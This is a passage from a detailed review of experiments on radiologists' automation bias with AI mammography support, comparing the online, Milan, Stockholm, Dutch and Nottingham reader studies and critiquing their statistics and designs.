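Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, who included Dratsch from the Cologne experiment, recruited 92 radiologists, about two-thirds from Iran and the rest from Europe. Each radiologist rated the same 15 mammograms on their own computer, choosing a BI-RADS category for each breast. This gave 30 ratings per person and 2,760 in total. The radiologists believed a real AI system was supporting them, but the researchers had prepared all the suggestions in advance.

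Of the 30 suggestions, 22 were correct, four were too high and four were too low. Six of the wrong suggestions were off by one category and two were off by two. The researchers kept most errors small because they thought large ones would make the radiologists distrust the system. As in Cologne, a correct answer was one that matched a reference category, not one that detected a cancer.

The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to seven groups. Three groups were used to test explanations. One had only the suggestions, one also had heatmaps, and the third had both of these and "case attributes", a bar chart that supposedly showed how much features such as the shape and margin of a mass, or the woman's age, had influenced the suggestion. The other four groups had all of this information and were used to test attitudes to AI. Before starting, one watched a video about the strengths of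 medical AI, one about its weaknesses, one about both, and one watched no video.

A senior radiologist drew the heatmaps by hand around the area most likely to be abnormal, using green, yellow and red to show increasing probability of cancer. A senior radiologist, rather than software, also chose the values in the bar charts.

The simulated system hid each piece of information until the radiologist opened it, so the researchers could record what radiologists looked at and when. Radiologists opened the suggestion for 84% of the mammograms and the heatmap for 83% of those that had one. They viewed the case attributes for more than two seconds only 9% of the time.

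### Neither explanations nor videos made a significant difference

The radiologists chose the correct category 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 28% when it was wrong. This drop of 50 percentage points is similar to the drops in Cologne. Overall they got 64% of the ratings right, whereas copying every suggestion would have scored 73%.

Readers followed suggestions that were too low more often than those that were too high. Their ratings were too low in 73% of cases when the suggestion was too low, and too high in 58% when it was too high. The published results from Cologne did not settle how often readers follow suggestions that are too low, which are the more dangerous kind of error. Readers followed them most of the time here, but the 73% figure comes from only four breasts.

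As in Cologne, the wrongly labelled breasts may have been harder to rate, but that is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because the average error on nearly all of them was in the direction of the wrong suggestion.

Diagnostic errors did not differ significantly between the three explanation groups or between the four video groups. The videos featured authorities on medical AI but covered AI in general, not the system the radiologists were about to use. Kunar and Watson's blunter warning to ignore the prompts reduced misses only when half the images showed cancer.

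Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues also looked at whether the videos affected particular kinds of decision. In some ratings, for example, a radiologist opened a correct suggestion and then chose a lower category. Radiologists who had watched only praise of AI made 4% of these ratings, when about 14% would be expected from one of seven equal groups. Praise may therefore have made radiologists less inclined to reject correct suggestions. But the researchers examined many such patterns without planning to in advance, and some would appear by chance.

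### How the radiologists reached right and wrong answers

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues used records of what each radiologist opened to trace several "pathways" to a rating. The table leaves out the rarest. Each percentage is a share of all ratings with the same outcome. The percentages are approximate, since the published figures for correct ratings add up to 104%. The average time across all mammograms was 79 seconds.

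| Final rating | How the radiologist reached it | Share | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Opened a correct suggestion and agreed | 76% | no clear pattern |
| Correct | Opened a wrong suggestion and overruled it | 13% | 89 s |
| Correct | Did not open the suggestion | 15% | 63 s |
| Too high | Opened a suggestion that was too high | about 33% | 113 s |
| Too high | Opened a correct suggestion but went higher | 46% | 95 s |
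| Too high | Did not open the suggestion | 17% | 59 s |
| Too low | Opened a suggestion that was too low | 54% | 75 s |
| Too low | Opened a correct suggestion but went lower | about 25% | 82 s |
| Too low | Did not open the suggestion | 18% | 67 s |

Radiologists who overruled a wrong suggestion took ten seconds longer than average, and ratings were more accurate on mammograms that took longer than average. These results don't establish that radiologists resisted the error because they looked more carefully, since the longest time in the table, 113 seconds, was for radiologists who opened a suggestion that was too high and ended up with too high a rating. Perhaps they spent the extra time looking for something that would justify the suggestion.

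Radiologists who followed a suggestion that was too low took 75 seconds, slightly less than average. If that difference is real, readers hesitated least over the errors most likely to delay a diagnosis. The evidence is weak because the times cover the whole mammogram, while the wrong suggestion concerned only one breast, and because the times varied widely (standard deviation 71 seconds).

Only four of the 30 suggestions were too low, yet they led to more than half of the ratings that were too low. Most ratings that were too high did not come from a suggestion that was too high. In the largest group of these, the radiologist had opened a correct suggestion and given a higher rating, usually to a breast with a benign finding.

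When radiologists disagreed with the simulated system, they were wrong 70% of the time. A remedy that only made them disagree more often would therefore have lowered their accuracy. To be useful, a heatmap would have to help them tell the eight wrong suggestions from the 22 correct ones.

### How much weight the negative result can bear

The 92 radiologists were in seven groups, only one of which had no heatmaps. If the groups were of similar size, each had about 13 radiologists, who together made about 104 ratings of the eight wrongly labelled breasts. A difference of 12 percentage points between two groups of that size could easily be due to chance, even before accounting for the fact that ratings by the same person tend to be similar.

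The way the researchers measured errors may be a bigger problem. They report average errors of 0.06 and 0.05 of a category for radiologists with more and less experience of AI. More than a third of all ratings were wrong by at least one category, so the averages can be this small only if ratings that were too low counted as negative errors and cancelled out those that were too high.

Such an average could hardly detect protection from wrong suggestions, because half of the eight that the researchers planted were too high and half too low. Even if heatmaps had stopped every reader from following any of them, the changes in the ratings would have nearly cancelled out, moving the average by only two or three hundredths of a category. If Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues compared the explanation groups with this measure, their result is weak evidence about whether heatmaps helped.

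Some evidence does not depend on the average. Radiologists who underrated a breast after opening a suggestion that was too low were spread fairly evenly across all seven groups. If heatmaps had a very large benefit, these radiologists would probably have been concentrated in the group without heatmaps, but a moderate benefit might not have produced that pattern.

Radiologists may also have looked at the heatmaps at the wrong time. They opened the heatmap before the suggestion in 52% of cases and after it in only 9%. Most therefore seem to have used the heatmap to find out where to look rather than to check a suggestion they had already seen.

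### The Milan experiment and its two measures

Pesapane and colleagues tested six breast radiologists at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan between March and June 2024. Each read the same 200 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, in three sessions at least a month apart. They worked first unaided, then with suggestions from an AI system, and finally with suggestions and heatmaps.

The suggestions in this experiment came from working software, unlike those in the online test. The researchers changed 30% of the software's BI-RADS-like suggestions by one category without telling the radiologists. The software also produced the heatmaps, using Grad-CAM, a common method that calculates which parts of an image contributed most to a neural network's output.

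For some mammograms, the radiologist saw the suggestion before making a decision. Pesapane and colleagues called it automation bias when the radiologist then followed an altered suggestion. For others, the radiologist gave a first reading before seeing the suggestion. The researchers called it "anchoring-related revision bias" when the radiologist changed a correct first reading towards an altered suggestion. Altering the suggestions for 30% of 200 mammograms gives 60 mammograms, or 360 readings across six radiologists, which fits the 180 reported for each measure.

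The second name is confusing because anchoring usually means being pulled towards a number one has already seen. Branch, Santana and Hegdé (2022), in *Biasing Influence of ‘Mental Shortcuts’ on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, tested anchoring in this usual sense on 27 radiologists. Before each mammogram, the radiologists saw a random percentage presented as a colleague's estimate of the chance of cancer. They gave their own estimate before seeing the image and another after.

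The first estimates followed the random number closely (a correlation of 0.68), which was reasonable because the radiologists had no other information. But the final estimates did no better than chance at separating mammograms with and without cancer. In a second study, 15 of the 27 radiologists also read some mammograms without seeing a number. Their estimates for these mammograms had an area under the curve of 0.71, compared with 0.48 when they had seen a number. This measure is the probability that a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer gets a higher estimate than one without, so 0.5 is chance.

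Complete disregard of the image is an extreme result, and the procedure may have encouraged it. The radiologists had to commit to a figure before they had any evidence, and each read only a few mammograms at a conference. Still, the experiment shows that a number can mislead radiologists even when they think it came from a person.

In Milan, a suggestion shown first could act as an anchor in this sense. When radiologists read first, the anchor would be their own answer, and a radiologist firmly anchored to it would not change it. But the measure called anchoring bias counts cases in which radiologists abandoned a correct first answer, so "abandoned correct readings" is a clearer name.

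### Results with and without heatmaps

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports the counts and the statistical results in the table. The raw odds ratios are calculated from the counts.

| Measure | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps | Raw odds ratio | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed a wrong suggestion shown first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) | 0.38 | 0.56 (0.44 to 0.71) |
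| Abandoned a correct first reading | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) | 0.41 | 0.61 (0.48 to 0.78) |

The odds of an event are the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it did not. When wrong suggestions were shown first, the odds of readers following the suggestions were 65/115 without heatmaps and 32/148 with heatmaps. Dividing the second by the first gives the raw odds ratio of 0.38. A ratio of 1 would mean that heatmaps made no difference.

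The adjusted odds ratios come from mixed-effects models, which can allow for some readers being more easily misled than others. They imply a smaller benefit than the counts do. Starting from 36.1%, an odds ratio of 0.56 would lower the rate to about 24%, a reduction of a third instead of a half, though this conversion is only rough for a mixed-effects model. Both adjusted results are statistically significant (p < 0.001), but their intervals look narrow for an experiment with six readers from one hospital. If all the readings are treated as independent, the counts alone give an interval of about 0.24 to 0.62 for the first measure, which is about twice as wide as the adjusted interval on a logarithmic scale.

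The readings in which radiologists abandoned a correct answer are the better evidence that suggestions misled them. If a radiologist records a correct category, sees a wrong one and then switches, the suggestion almost certainly caused the change, whereas a radiologist who sees the suggestion first might have chosen the same wrong category without it. The true share of correct answers abandoned is somewhat higher than 33.9%, because the 180 readings seem to include some in which the first answer was already wrong. The radiologists' unaided accuracy on the unaltered mammograms was 86.2%. If their first readings of the altered ones were about as accurate, they abandoned roughly 39% of their correct answers without heatmaps and 20% with them.

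*Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, once alone and once with AI support. The experts abandoned a correct independent judgement after wrong advice at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made their estimates depend more on the AI's figure. The Milan rate was much higher. The tasks are too different to say why, although the Milan system was wrong unusually often.

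Readers who change their minds after seeing the AI's output are not always deferring to it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some radiology residents said they had revised their ratings because they trusted the AI over their own judgement, but others said its output had helped them notice something they had overlooked. The second reason could apply in Milan when the software had highlighted a real finding and the researchers had then altered the category.

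### Reading first gave little protection

The radiologists went wrong about as often when they read the mammogram first (61 times) as when they saw the suggestion first (65 times), so forming an opinion beforehand seems to have done little to protect them. The two counts are not exactly comparable, because the 65 include some readings that would have been wrong without any suggestion. The 61 include only readings that were correct before the suggestion appeared, which should have made reading first look better.

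Kunar's untrained participants did benefit from searching before they saw the prompts, probably because this kept misplaced boxes from diverting their attention. With a wrong category, the reader and the system disagree about how suspicious a finding is, and the effect is the same whether the category appears before or after the reader's search.

Despite this result, Pesapane recommends in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that radiologists form their own reading before opening the AI's output, as the easiest protection against anchoring. Recording that first reading also lets a department see how often its readers change their minds and whether they were right to. But the Milan figures do not show that the order of reading prevents errors by itself.

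### Why the two experiments disagree

The online test could have missed a real benefit from heatmaps, for the reasons given above. In the Milan experiment, all six radiologists had heatmaps only in the final session, so any benefit seen in that session could have had another cause.

By the session with heatmaps, the radiologists had read the same 200 mammograms twice. A month is long enough to forget many images, but perhaps not the difficult ones. They had also spent a session with a system that was wrong in at least three suggestions out of ten. Nobody told them about the errors, but whenever the system disagreed with a reading they had already made and felt sure of, they had a reason to trust it less. Greater wariness would have reduced both measures, as the heatmaps appeared to do. Random assignment rules out this explanation in the online test.

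Wariness should also have made the radiologists reject more of the correct suggestions. Their accuracy on the unaltered mammograms was 90.1% in the last session, compared with 86.2% unaided, so they cannot have rejected correct suggestions indiscriminately. But practice with the same images may have raised that figure too. AuntMinnieEurope does not report their accuracy with AI alone, which would show whether adding heatmaps made them more or less willing to accept correct suggestions.

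Another difficulty is that the Milan heatmaps presumably still came from the software's original analysis, because the researchers altered the category afterwards. If the software found a suspicious mass and suggested category 4, and the researchers changed this to 3, the heatmap would still highlight the mass. It would direct the radiologist to the right place, and might look too alarming for a category 3.

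Readers would seldom get this help with a real AI error. If the software misses a mass, the same faulty analysis produces both the low category and the heatmap, so the heatmap will probably leave the mass uncoloured or highlight something else. The Milan experiment, by contrast, often paired a wrong label with a sound analysis. Its heatmaps may protect readers much less when the software has failed to detect a cancer.

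The hand-drawn heatmaps in the online test marked the area most likely to be abnormal, and their colours stood for the probability of cancer. The published description of the method does not say whether the radiologist who drew them chose colours to match each breast's true category or the suggestion shown to readers. If the colours matched the true category, the heatmaps contradicted the wrong suggestions more plainly than a Grad-CAM map could, and readers still did not benefit. If they matched the suggestion, the heatmaps made the error look more convincing.

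Computed heatmaps are also much less precise than drawn ones. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) tested heatmaps from three neural networks on 1,345 mammogram images with cancer. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map lay on the cancer, or within 5 mm of it, in 58% of the images of less dense breasts and 44% of those of dense breasts. (Dense tissue looks white on a mammogram and can hide cancers.) About half of the gap came from differences between the cases, mainly that cancers in the dense breasts were more often calcifications. The networks were research models working on digitised film, and commercial software may do better. But a Grad-CAM map that points away from the cancer is not a reliable sign that the network's verdict is wrong.

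A heatmap that marks the right spot also doesn't prove that the network's assessment is sound. Jaheen notes that a map can mark the cancer while the network relies on other parts of the image. Pesapane similarly warns residents that a heatmap "indicates where, not why" and can make an incorrect assessment more convincing.

Readers who use heatmaps to check suggestions may therefore reject correct ones. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a case in which an AI system correctly classed a lesion as malignant. Seven of the eight readers thought its heatmap focused on the wrong region, and seven kept their original verdict of benign. The researchers picked this as an example of a controversial case, so it does not show how often this happens.

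The readers also differed. More than half of the radiologists in the online test read fewer than ten mammograms a week, and 71% had never used CAD or AI, whereas the Milan participants were breast radiologists at a cancer institute. Using a heatmap as a check requires judging the highlighted area independently, and people who rarely read mammograms may not do that well enough to overrule a suggestion. The online readers also worked on ordinary screens, which may have hidden fine calcifications.

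The results within the Milan group do not obviously support this explanation. When the suggestion came first, heatmaps reduced the share of wrong suggestions that the two least experienced radiologists followed from 41.7% to 20.0%, the largest drop in percentage points. For the two most experienced, the share fell from 30.0% to about one in six. But even the least experienced of these specialists may read far more mammograms than most participants in the online test, and each experience group consisted of two people.

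Of these explanations, the order of the sessions and the altered labels are the most serious, because both could make heatmaps look useful when they are not, or exaggerate how useful they would be in a clinic. The Milan result is a good reason to test heatmaps further, but not yet to rely on them to expose a missed cancer.

### What a decisive test would need

A better experiment would randomly assign readers to see each mammogram with or without a heatmap, and with a correct or a wrong suggestion, so that the difficulty of the images could not explain the result. Each reader would see all the conditions in mixed order, so that growing distrust of the system would affect every condition equally.

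The wrong suggestions should include the software's real errors, shown with the heatmaps it produced for them. The researchers could also alter the categories of other mammograms, as in Milan. If heatmaps helped readers with altered categories but not with real errors, the benefit would come from the mismatch between a sound analysis and a false label. Some mammograms could carry a plausible heatmap unrelated to the software's analysis. If readers then followed more wrong suggestions than they did with no heatmap, the mere presence of a heatmap would explain the increase.

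The main results should be the share of wrong suggestions that readers follow, counted separately for those too high and those too low, and the share of correct suggestions that readers reject. Averages in which the two kinds of error cancel out would be useless. For cancers, the researchers should also record whether the reader recalls the woman and marks the right place.

The experiment would have to be larger than the one in Milan. It would need about 225 readings with wrong suggestions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 36% to 24%, which is roughly the size of the adjusted effect. That figure assumes that all readings are independent. The real number would be higher because readings by the same person are related. A few dozen breast radiologists could provide enough readings if the test set contained many planted errors.

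*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised crossover trial on this scale, in which 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding on 50 head scans. They worked without AI, with AI predictions alone, and with predictions plus marked areas on the scan. The AI was wrong 20% of the time. Correct predictions with marked areas raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by 84% compared with no AI. Participants lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice.

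The design would suit mammography well, but the reported gain does not show whether heatmaps guard against wrong advice. It is the difference between reading with correct, annotated advice and reading without AI, so it combines the benefit of the advice with that of the annotations. Testing whether heatmaps protect readers requires comparing wrong advice with annotations to the same wrong advice without them.

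Few researchers have made that comparison in breast imaging. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (2026), a systematic review by several of the Milan researchers, found 14 eligible studies of explanation methods and concluded that tests with readers are still uncommon. It calls for trials to test whether explanations improve decisions or only make the output more persuasive.

The same test could include other remedies, such as the system Hall (2026) describes in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*. Presented at a radiology conference in December 2026, it tells the reader how reliable the AI's interpretation of a mammogram is. The reader needs to know whether to believe a particular suggestion, and a reliability rating addresses that more directly than a heatmap does. Hall reports a sensitivity of 93% with the system, but high sensitivity does not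 show that readers would resist the remaining errors, especially any that the system rates as reliable.

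## The Stockholm reader study: AI information and the threshold for recall

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues showed radiologists the unaltered output of Lunit's commercial AI system, so all the errors were the software's own. In the Cologne, online and Milan experiments, researchers planted the wrong suggestions. With Lunit's output on the screen, the radiologists missed more cancers but raised far fewer false alarms. The AI may have misled them about particular women, or it may have made them less willing to recall anyone. The 2004 data from City University London have the same ambiguity.

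### Two rounds of double reading

Half of the 758 women received a cancer diagnosis within two years of the mammogram, so the cancers include some that the original screening missed. The other half stayed healthy for at least two years.

Three radiologists first repeated the whole Swedish procedure without AI. Two of them shared the first reading, each taking half of the mammograms. The third was the second reader for all 758 and did not know the first reader's decisions. Two of the three then discussed every mammogram that either reader had flagged. Six weeks later, they repeated the procedure with Lunit's scores and prompts visible from the start.

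| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sensitivity + specificity − 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologists without AI | 81% (307 of 379) | 67% (255 of 379) | 0.48 |
| Radiologists with AI | 75% (284 of 379) | 86% (326 of 379) | 0.61 |
| AI alone, cut-off of 40 | 69% (261 of 379) | 96% (364 of 379) | 0.65 |
| Original screening | 61% (232 of 379) | 98% (373 of 379) | 0.60 |

The last column shows the measure that Povyakalo and colleagues used for a reader's ability to discriminate. It rose from 0.48 to 0.61 with AI because specificity rose 19 points while sensitivity fell six. The radiologists recalled 71 fewer healthy women and 23 fewer women with cancer. The measure gives equal weight to sensitivity and specificity, so it can improve while readers miss more cancers. The AI alone scored higher than the radiologists who used it, although it missed 118 cancers and they missed 95.

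### Thirty-nine cancers lost and sixteen gained

The net loss of 23 is the difference between the 39 cancers that the radiologists recalled only without AI and the 16 that they recalled only with it. As in the UK trial, there was no repeat session without the software to show how many of these changes were ordinary inconsistency. But inconsistency should produce about as many gains as losses, and a split as uneven as 39 to 16 would arise by chance only about three times in 1,000.

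The net loss arose in the individual readings, since the consensus discussions rejected the same number of flagged cancers, 11, in each session. In the session with AI, the first readers withdrew 66 of their original flags, 25 of them on cancers, and added two new ones. The second reader withdrew 102, including 32 on cancers, and added four.

Double reading limited the harm. The readers withdrew 57 flags from women with cancer and added five, but the number of cancers with at least one flag fell only from 318 to 295, because one reader often kept a flag that the other had withdrawn. Double reading would protect less if both readers trusted the same wrong score.

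The AI did little to draw attention to overlooked cancers, which was the original purpose of CAD. Neither reader had flagged 61 of the cancers without AI, and at most five of these were flagged with it. At least 11 of the 16 additional cancers recalled with AI must therefore have come from the discussions, where the radiologists had rejected a flagged cancer without AI but recalled it with AI.

Most of the net loss (15 of 23) was in invasive cancers of 15 mm or less. But some of the lost cancers were more advanced, as the number of detected cancers that had spread to the lymph nodes fell from 77 to 68.

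### The findings that readers gave up

The radiologists rated each mammogram on a five-point scale similar to BI-RADS. Of the 168 flags they withdrew, 161 were on mammograms they had originally rated 3. The first readers withdrew 30% of their flags at this level and the second reader 48%. They withdrew very few flags on mammograms rated 4 or 5.

The paper gives overall withdrawal rates of 21% for the first readers and 41% for the second. The second figure seems to leave out the mammograms that this reader had rated 5. Including them brings it down to about 25%, so the readers differed less than the paper suggests. (It is unclear whether the second reader was the more experienced, as one of the paper's tables has it, or the less experienced, as its methods section implies.)

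The next table combines the readers' figures for the four most common signs. A mammogram with two signs counts under both.

| Sign | Flagged readings | Flags withdrawn with AI | Withdrawn flags that were on cancers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distorted tissue | 202 | 46 (23%) | 10 |
| Asymmetry | 166 | 34 (20%) | 4 |
| Mass | 518 | 73 (14%) | 29 |
| Calcifications | 215 | 17 (8%) | 12 |

Readers gave up distortions and asymmetries most easily. The counts do not support the conclusion by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues that mistaken withdrawals were also more common for these subtle signs. Most of the distortions and asymmetries that readers gave up were false alarms, so dropping them was usually right. Readers rarely gave up calcifications, but they were wrong in 12 of the 17 cases where they did. Mistaken withdrawals made up 5% to 6% of all flagged readings for distortions, for masses and for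 calcifications, and about 2% for asymmetries.

Readers withdrew about a quarter of their flags on mammograms where they had noted one sign. Where they had noted three or more, first readers withdrew only 6% and the second reader only 2%.

### A higher threshold or a misleading score

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish two types of automation bias. In one, the software shifts the reader's recall threshold towards its own, so misses and false alarms change in opposite directions. In the other, the reader relies on a wrong output for a particular mammogram, which can add errors of both kinds. They think a screening programme might use the first type, for instance to make readers' thresholds more alike, but should avoid the second.

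A higher threshold alone cannot explain the Stockholm results. On the bell-curve assumption used earlier for Studies 1 and 2, raising specificity from 67% to 86% without better discrimination would have cut sensitivity from 81% to about 60%, but the radiologists' sensitivity fell only to 75%. Unless the improvement came from practice, the AI must have helped them work out which of their doubtful findings were harmless.

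The reason they lost the 39 cancers is less clear. They may have raised their threshold for recall generally, or they may have accepted the low scores that Lunit's system gave some doubtful mammograms. The system was much more specific than the unaided radiologists, so accepting its low scores would reduce recalls of women both with and without cancer. The totals would then look like a higher threshold even if the readers judged every other mammogram as before. The mammograms that the AI flagged could separate the two explanations, because readers with a generally higher threshold would dismiss some of those findings too, while readers who were following the AI would keep them. However, the published results do not break down the lost cancers by AI score.

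A Dutch experiment suggests that software can mislead readers about individual cases without changing their threshold for recall. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias and Timing of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support in Screening Mammography*, asked nine screening radiologists to read 150 mammograms, half with cancer, in sessions held in random order. They deliberately included many cases that the software, Transpara, had misjudged. Judging from the published averages, it left nine of the 75 cancers unmarked and marked 39 of the 75 mammograms without cancer.

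With all the AI information on display, the radiologists' sensitivity stayed at 73% and their specificity was 75%, compared with 74% unaided. The software had a much lower threshold for recall, with a specificity of only 48% on this set, so the radiologists would have been expected to recall more women if they had drifted towards it. Perhaps they did not treat every mark as advice to recall, since the software classed many marked mammograms as only "intermediate".

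But the output did affect their judgement of individual mammograms. The area under the curve rose from 0.90 to 0.97 on the 102 mammograms that the AI had classed correctly, and fell from 0.38 to 0.21 on the 48 that it had classed wrongly. (Both values for the 48 are below 0.5 because these mammograms showed either cancers that the software rated as harmless or healthy breasts that it rated as suspicious.) The radiologists' sensitivity for the nine cancers that the AI missed fell from 27% to 12%, though this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

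### A cut-off set for ordinary screening

Lunit's cut-off of 40 suits ordinary screening, where nearly all women are healthy. In the Stockholm test set, about one in four of the mammograms that the AI classed as negative showed cancer (118 of 482). If the AI had the same sensitivity and specificity among 10,000 screened women, 50 of them with cancer, only about one in 600 negative mammograms would show cancer. A low score was therefore a poor reason to dismiss a finding in this experiment, although it would be reassuring in ordinary screening.

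The appropriate threshold depends on prevalence because the odds of cancer after seeing a sign are the odds beforehand multiplied by how much more common the sign is among women with cancer:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × (share of women with cancer who have the sign ÷ share of women without cancer who have it)

Suppose a faint sign is five times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. If one woman in 200 has cancer, the sign raises her chance to about one in 41. If half of the women have cancer, it raises the chance to five in six. A reader may sensibly dismiss the sign in the first setting, but would usually miss a cancer by dismissing it in the second.

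The radiologists avoided about three false alarms for every additional cancer they missed. The original screening results imply that, at a cancer rate of 0.5%, the programme accepted about five false alarms for each cancer it found. By that standard, the radiologists missed too many cancers for the false alarms they avoided, even though discrimination improved. They also could not have avoided false alarms on this scale in the original programme, where specificity was already 98% and false alarms were few.

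A similar mismatch could arise if a clinic uses AI to sort mammograms by risk. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect readers to lower their recall threshold for a list with many cancers and raise it for a list with few. A reader who used the same threshold for both lists would ignore what the sorting had shown about the chance of cancer.

### How prevalence changes recall

The gap between the original screening and the unaided test reading is larger than the effect of the AI. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues attribute the gap to the high proportion of cancers.

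Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect of prevalence more directly. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital, slowly enough to keep the cancer rate near 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a single session and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers.

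False alarms rose from 20% to 27%, but the change was not significant. The radiologists also knew the later session was an experiment, so prevalence was not the only difference. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated screening task in which adding fake targets made participants find more targets but almost tripled their false alarms. Together these results make it likely that the high proportion of cancers lowered the Stockholm radiologists' threshold for recall.

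But a stricter threshold for recall cannot explain the whole gap. On the same bell-curve assumption, raising the unaided radiologists' specificity to 98% would leave a sensitivity of only about 20%, whereas the original screening achieved 61%. The assumption is unreliable at such extremes, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the original readers were also better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. They knew about any symptoms and previous biopsies, which the test readers did not.

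The artificial setting may have contributed too. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine radiologists performed better in the clinic than when they reread the same mammograms in an experiment. *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* reports that five experienced readers recalled between 18.5% and 34% of cases in a laboratory with no limit on recalls. It suggests that readers may recall more readily when no patient will actually be called back.

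### Three readers, one order and no earlier images

The experiment had only three radiologists, so it cannot show how readers in general respond to the AI. Its statistical tests allow for chance in the choice of mammograms but not in the choice of readers. Two of the three, including the reader who did all the second readings, co-wrote the paper, so they knew what the experiment was meant to examine.

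All three read without AI first, so practice could have contributed to the change. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, offer some evidence against a practice effect. Five expert readers read the same test set twice under identical conditions, and their median sensitivity (70%) and specificity (82%) did not change. But that set had far fewer cancers than the Stockholm set and included earlier mammograms.

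Practice is a more plausible explanation for the faster reading. The average time for double reading fell from 21 seconds per examination without AI to 13 seconds with it. In the Dutch experiment, where the order of the sessions varied, radiologists took 32 seconds without AI and 35 with it, which was not a significant difference. The Stockholm radiologists may have searched less carefully because the AI had already marked the images, or they may have become quicker with practice.

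Soh and colleagues also found that test readings agreed least with real screening decisions when readers had no earlier images. Earlier images matter most for asymmetries and distorted tissue, because a reader can often dismiss such a finding if it looked the same two years before, or take it more seriously if it is new. Without them, the Stockholm radiologists had less evidence to weigh against a low AI score, and they may have relied on the score more than they would in a clinic.

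## The Nottingham eye-tracking study of a commercial AI's errors

In Stockholm, radiologists who used Lunit's system recalled fewer women both with and without cancer, but their decisions alone could not show why they missed so many more cancers. Researchers at the University of Nottingham chose a set of cases with far more of the same system's errors and recorded readers' eye movements. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, report that a typical reader working without the AI recalled 71% of the women whose cancers it had missed, but only 39% with its output on the screen. The readers' eye movements changed much less than their decisions, so reduced searching was probably not the main reason they missed these cancers.

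### Sixty mammograms, read twice

The ten readers worked in the NHS Breast Screening Programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. Each read 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with Lunit's output. Prompts again appeared at scores of 10 or more. The study reported in AuntMinnie's *AI-CAD could improve breast cancer detection* used the same cut-off to separate Lunit's positive from negative results.

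Of the 60 women, 40 had cancer. The AI had correctly marked 26 of the cancers and missed 14, and it had placed false marks on 14 of the 20 mammograms without cancer. Taib and colleagues chose this mix deliberately, and it made the AI look much worse than it usually is. The AI missed 35% of the cancers in this set, compared with 14% in a series of more than 1,000 women with invasive cancer that Hall (2025) describes in *New Study Examines Key Factors with False Negatives on AI Mammography Analysis*.

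As in the Stockholm study, the software itself made the errors, and the same people read the same images with and without AI. The result therefore cannot be due to differences between groups of readers or to how difficult the cancers were to detect.

### Fewer cancers found, but also fewer false alarms

The table gives the median results on the two kinds of mammogram that the AI got wrong. The percentages correspond to counts out of 14, some of which include a half because the median of ten readers is midway between the fifth- and sixth-ranked results. The p-values come from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

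| Mammograms | Correct without AI | Correct with AI | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 cancers that the AI missed | 71% (10 of 14) | 39% (5.5 of 14) | 0.002 |
| 14 mammograms without cancer that the AI marked | 21% (3 of 14) | 39% (5.5 of 14) | 0.004 |

Taib and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the readers' changes by size and checks whether gains and losses balance. With ten readers, the smallest possible p-value is 0.002, which requires all ten to change in the same direction. Every reader therefore apparently found fewer of these cancers with AI. The test does not account for chance in the choice of mammograms. Each cancer counts for seven percentage points, so a different set of 14 might have given a noticeably different figure.

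The cancers that Lunit missed were not exceptionally hard for people to detect. The Nottingham readers recalled 71% of them, whereas readers without CAD in the UK trial recalled only 43% of the cancers that CAD had missed. The Nottingham readers therefore had more correct decisions that an AI error could reverse.

The second row of the table is more surprising. Without AI, the typical reader recalled 11 of these 14 healthy women, a higher share than among the women with missed cancers. Their breasts must have looked suspicious to people as well as to software. With AI, the typical reader recalled only eight or nine of them, whereas readers who simply followed the marks would have kept recalling nearly all of them.

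One of the mammograms, which carried three marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10, suggests a reason. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on it without AI, but only two did with AI, according to AuntMinnie. The same mammogram would have counted as negative at the cut-off of 40 that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used in Stockholm. A reader who was already worried about an area may well have found a score of 35 reassuring. Most of the old CAD marks could not have had this effect because they carried no number.

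A general rise in the recall threshold would also reduce recalls in both groups of women. Under the bell-curve assumption used for the earlier studies, a rise large enough to cut recalls of the healthy women from 79% to 61% would lower sensitivity for the missed cancers from 71% to about 52%, but the readers' sensitivity fell to 39%. A higher threshold could therefore explain about three-fifths of the loss, and the lack of a mark on the cancer may explain the rest. This estimate is rough because the healthy mammograms had marks on them. The threshold rose by more than the calculation assumes if the marks made readers more suspicious, and by less if the low scores reassured them.

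Healthy mammograms without marks could help separate the two explanations, as they did in the UK trial, but the Nottingham set had only six, too few for a useful comparison.

### What the eye tracker recorded

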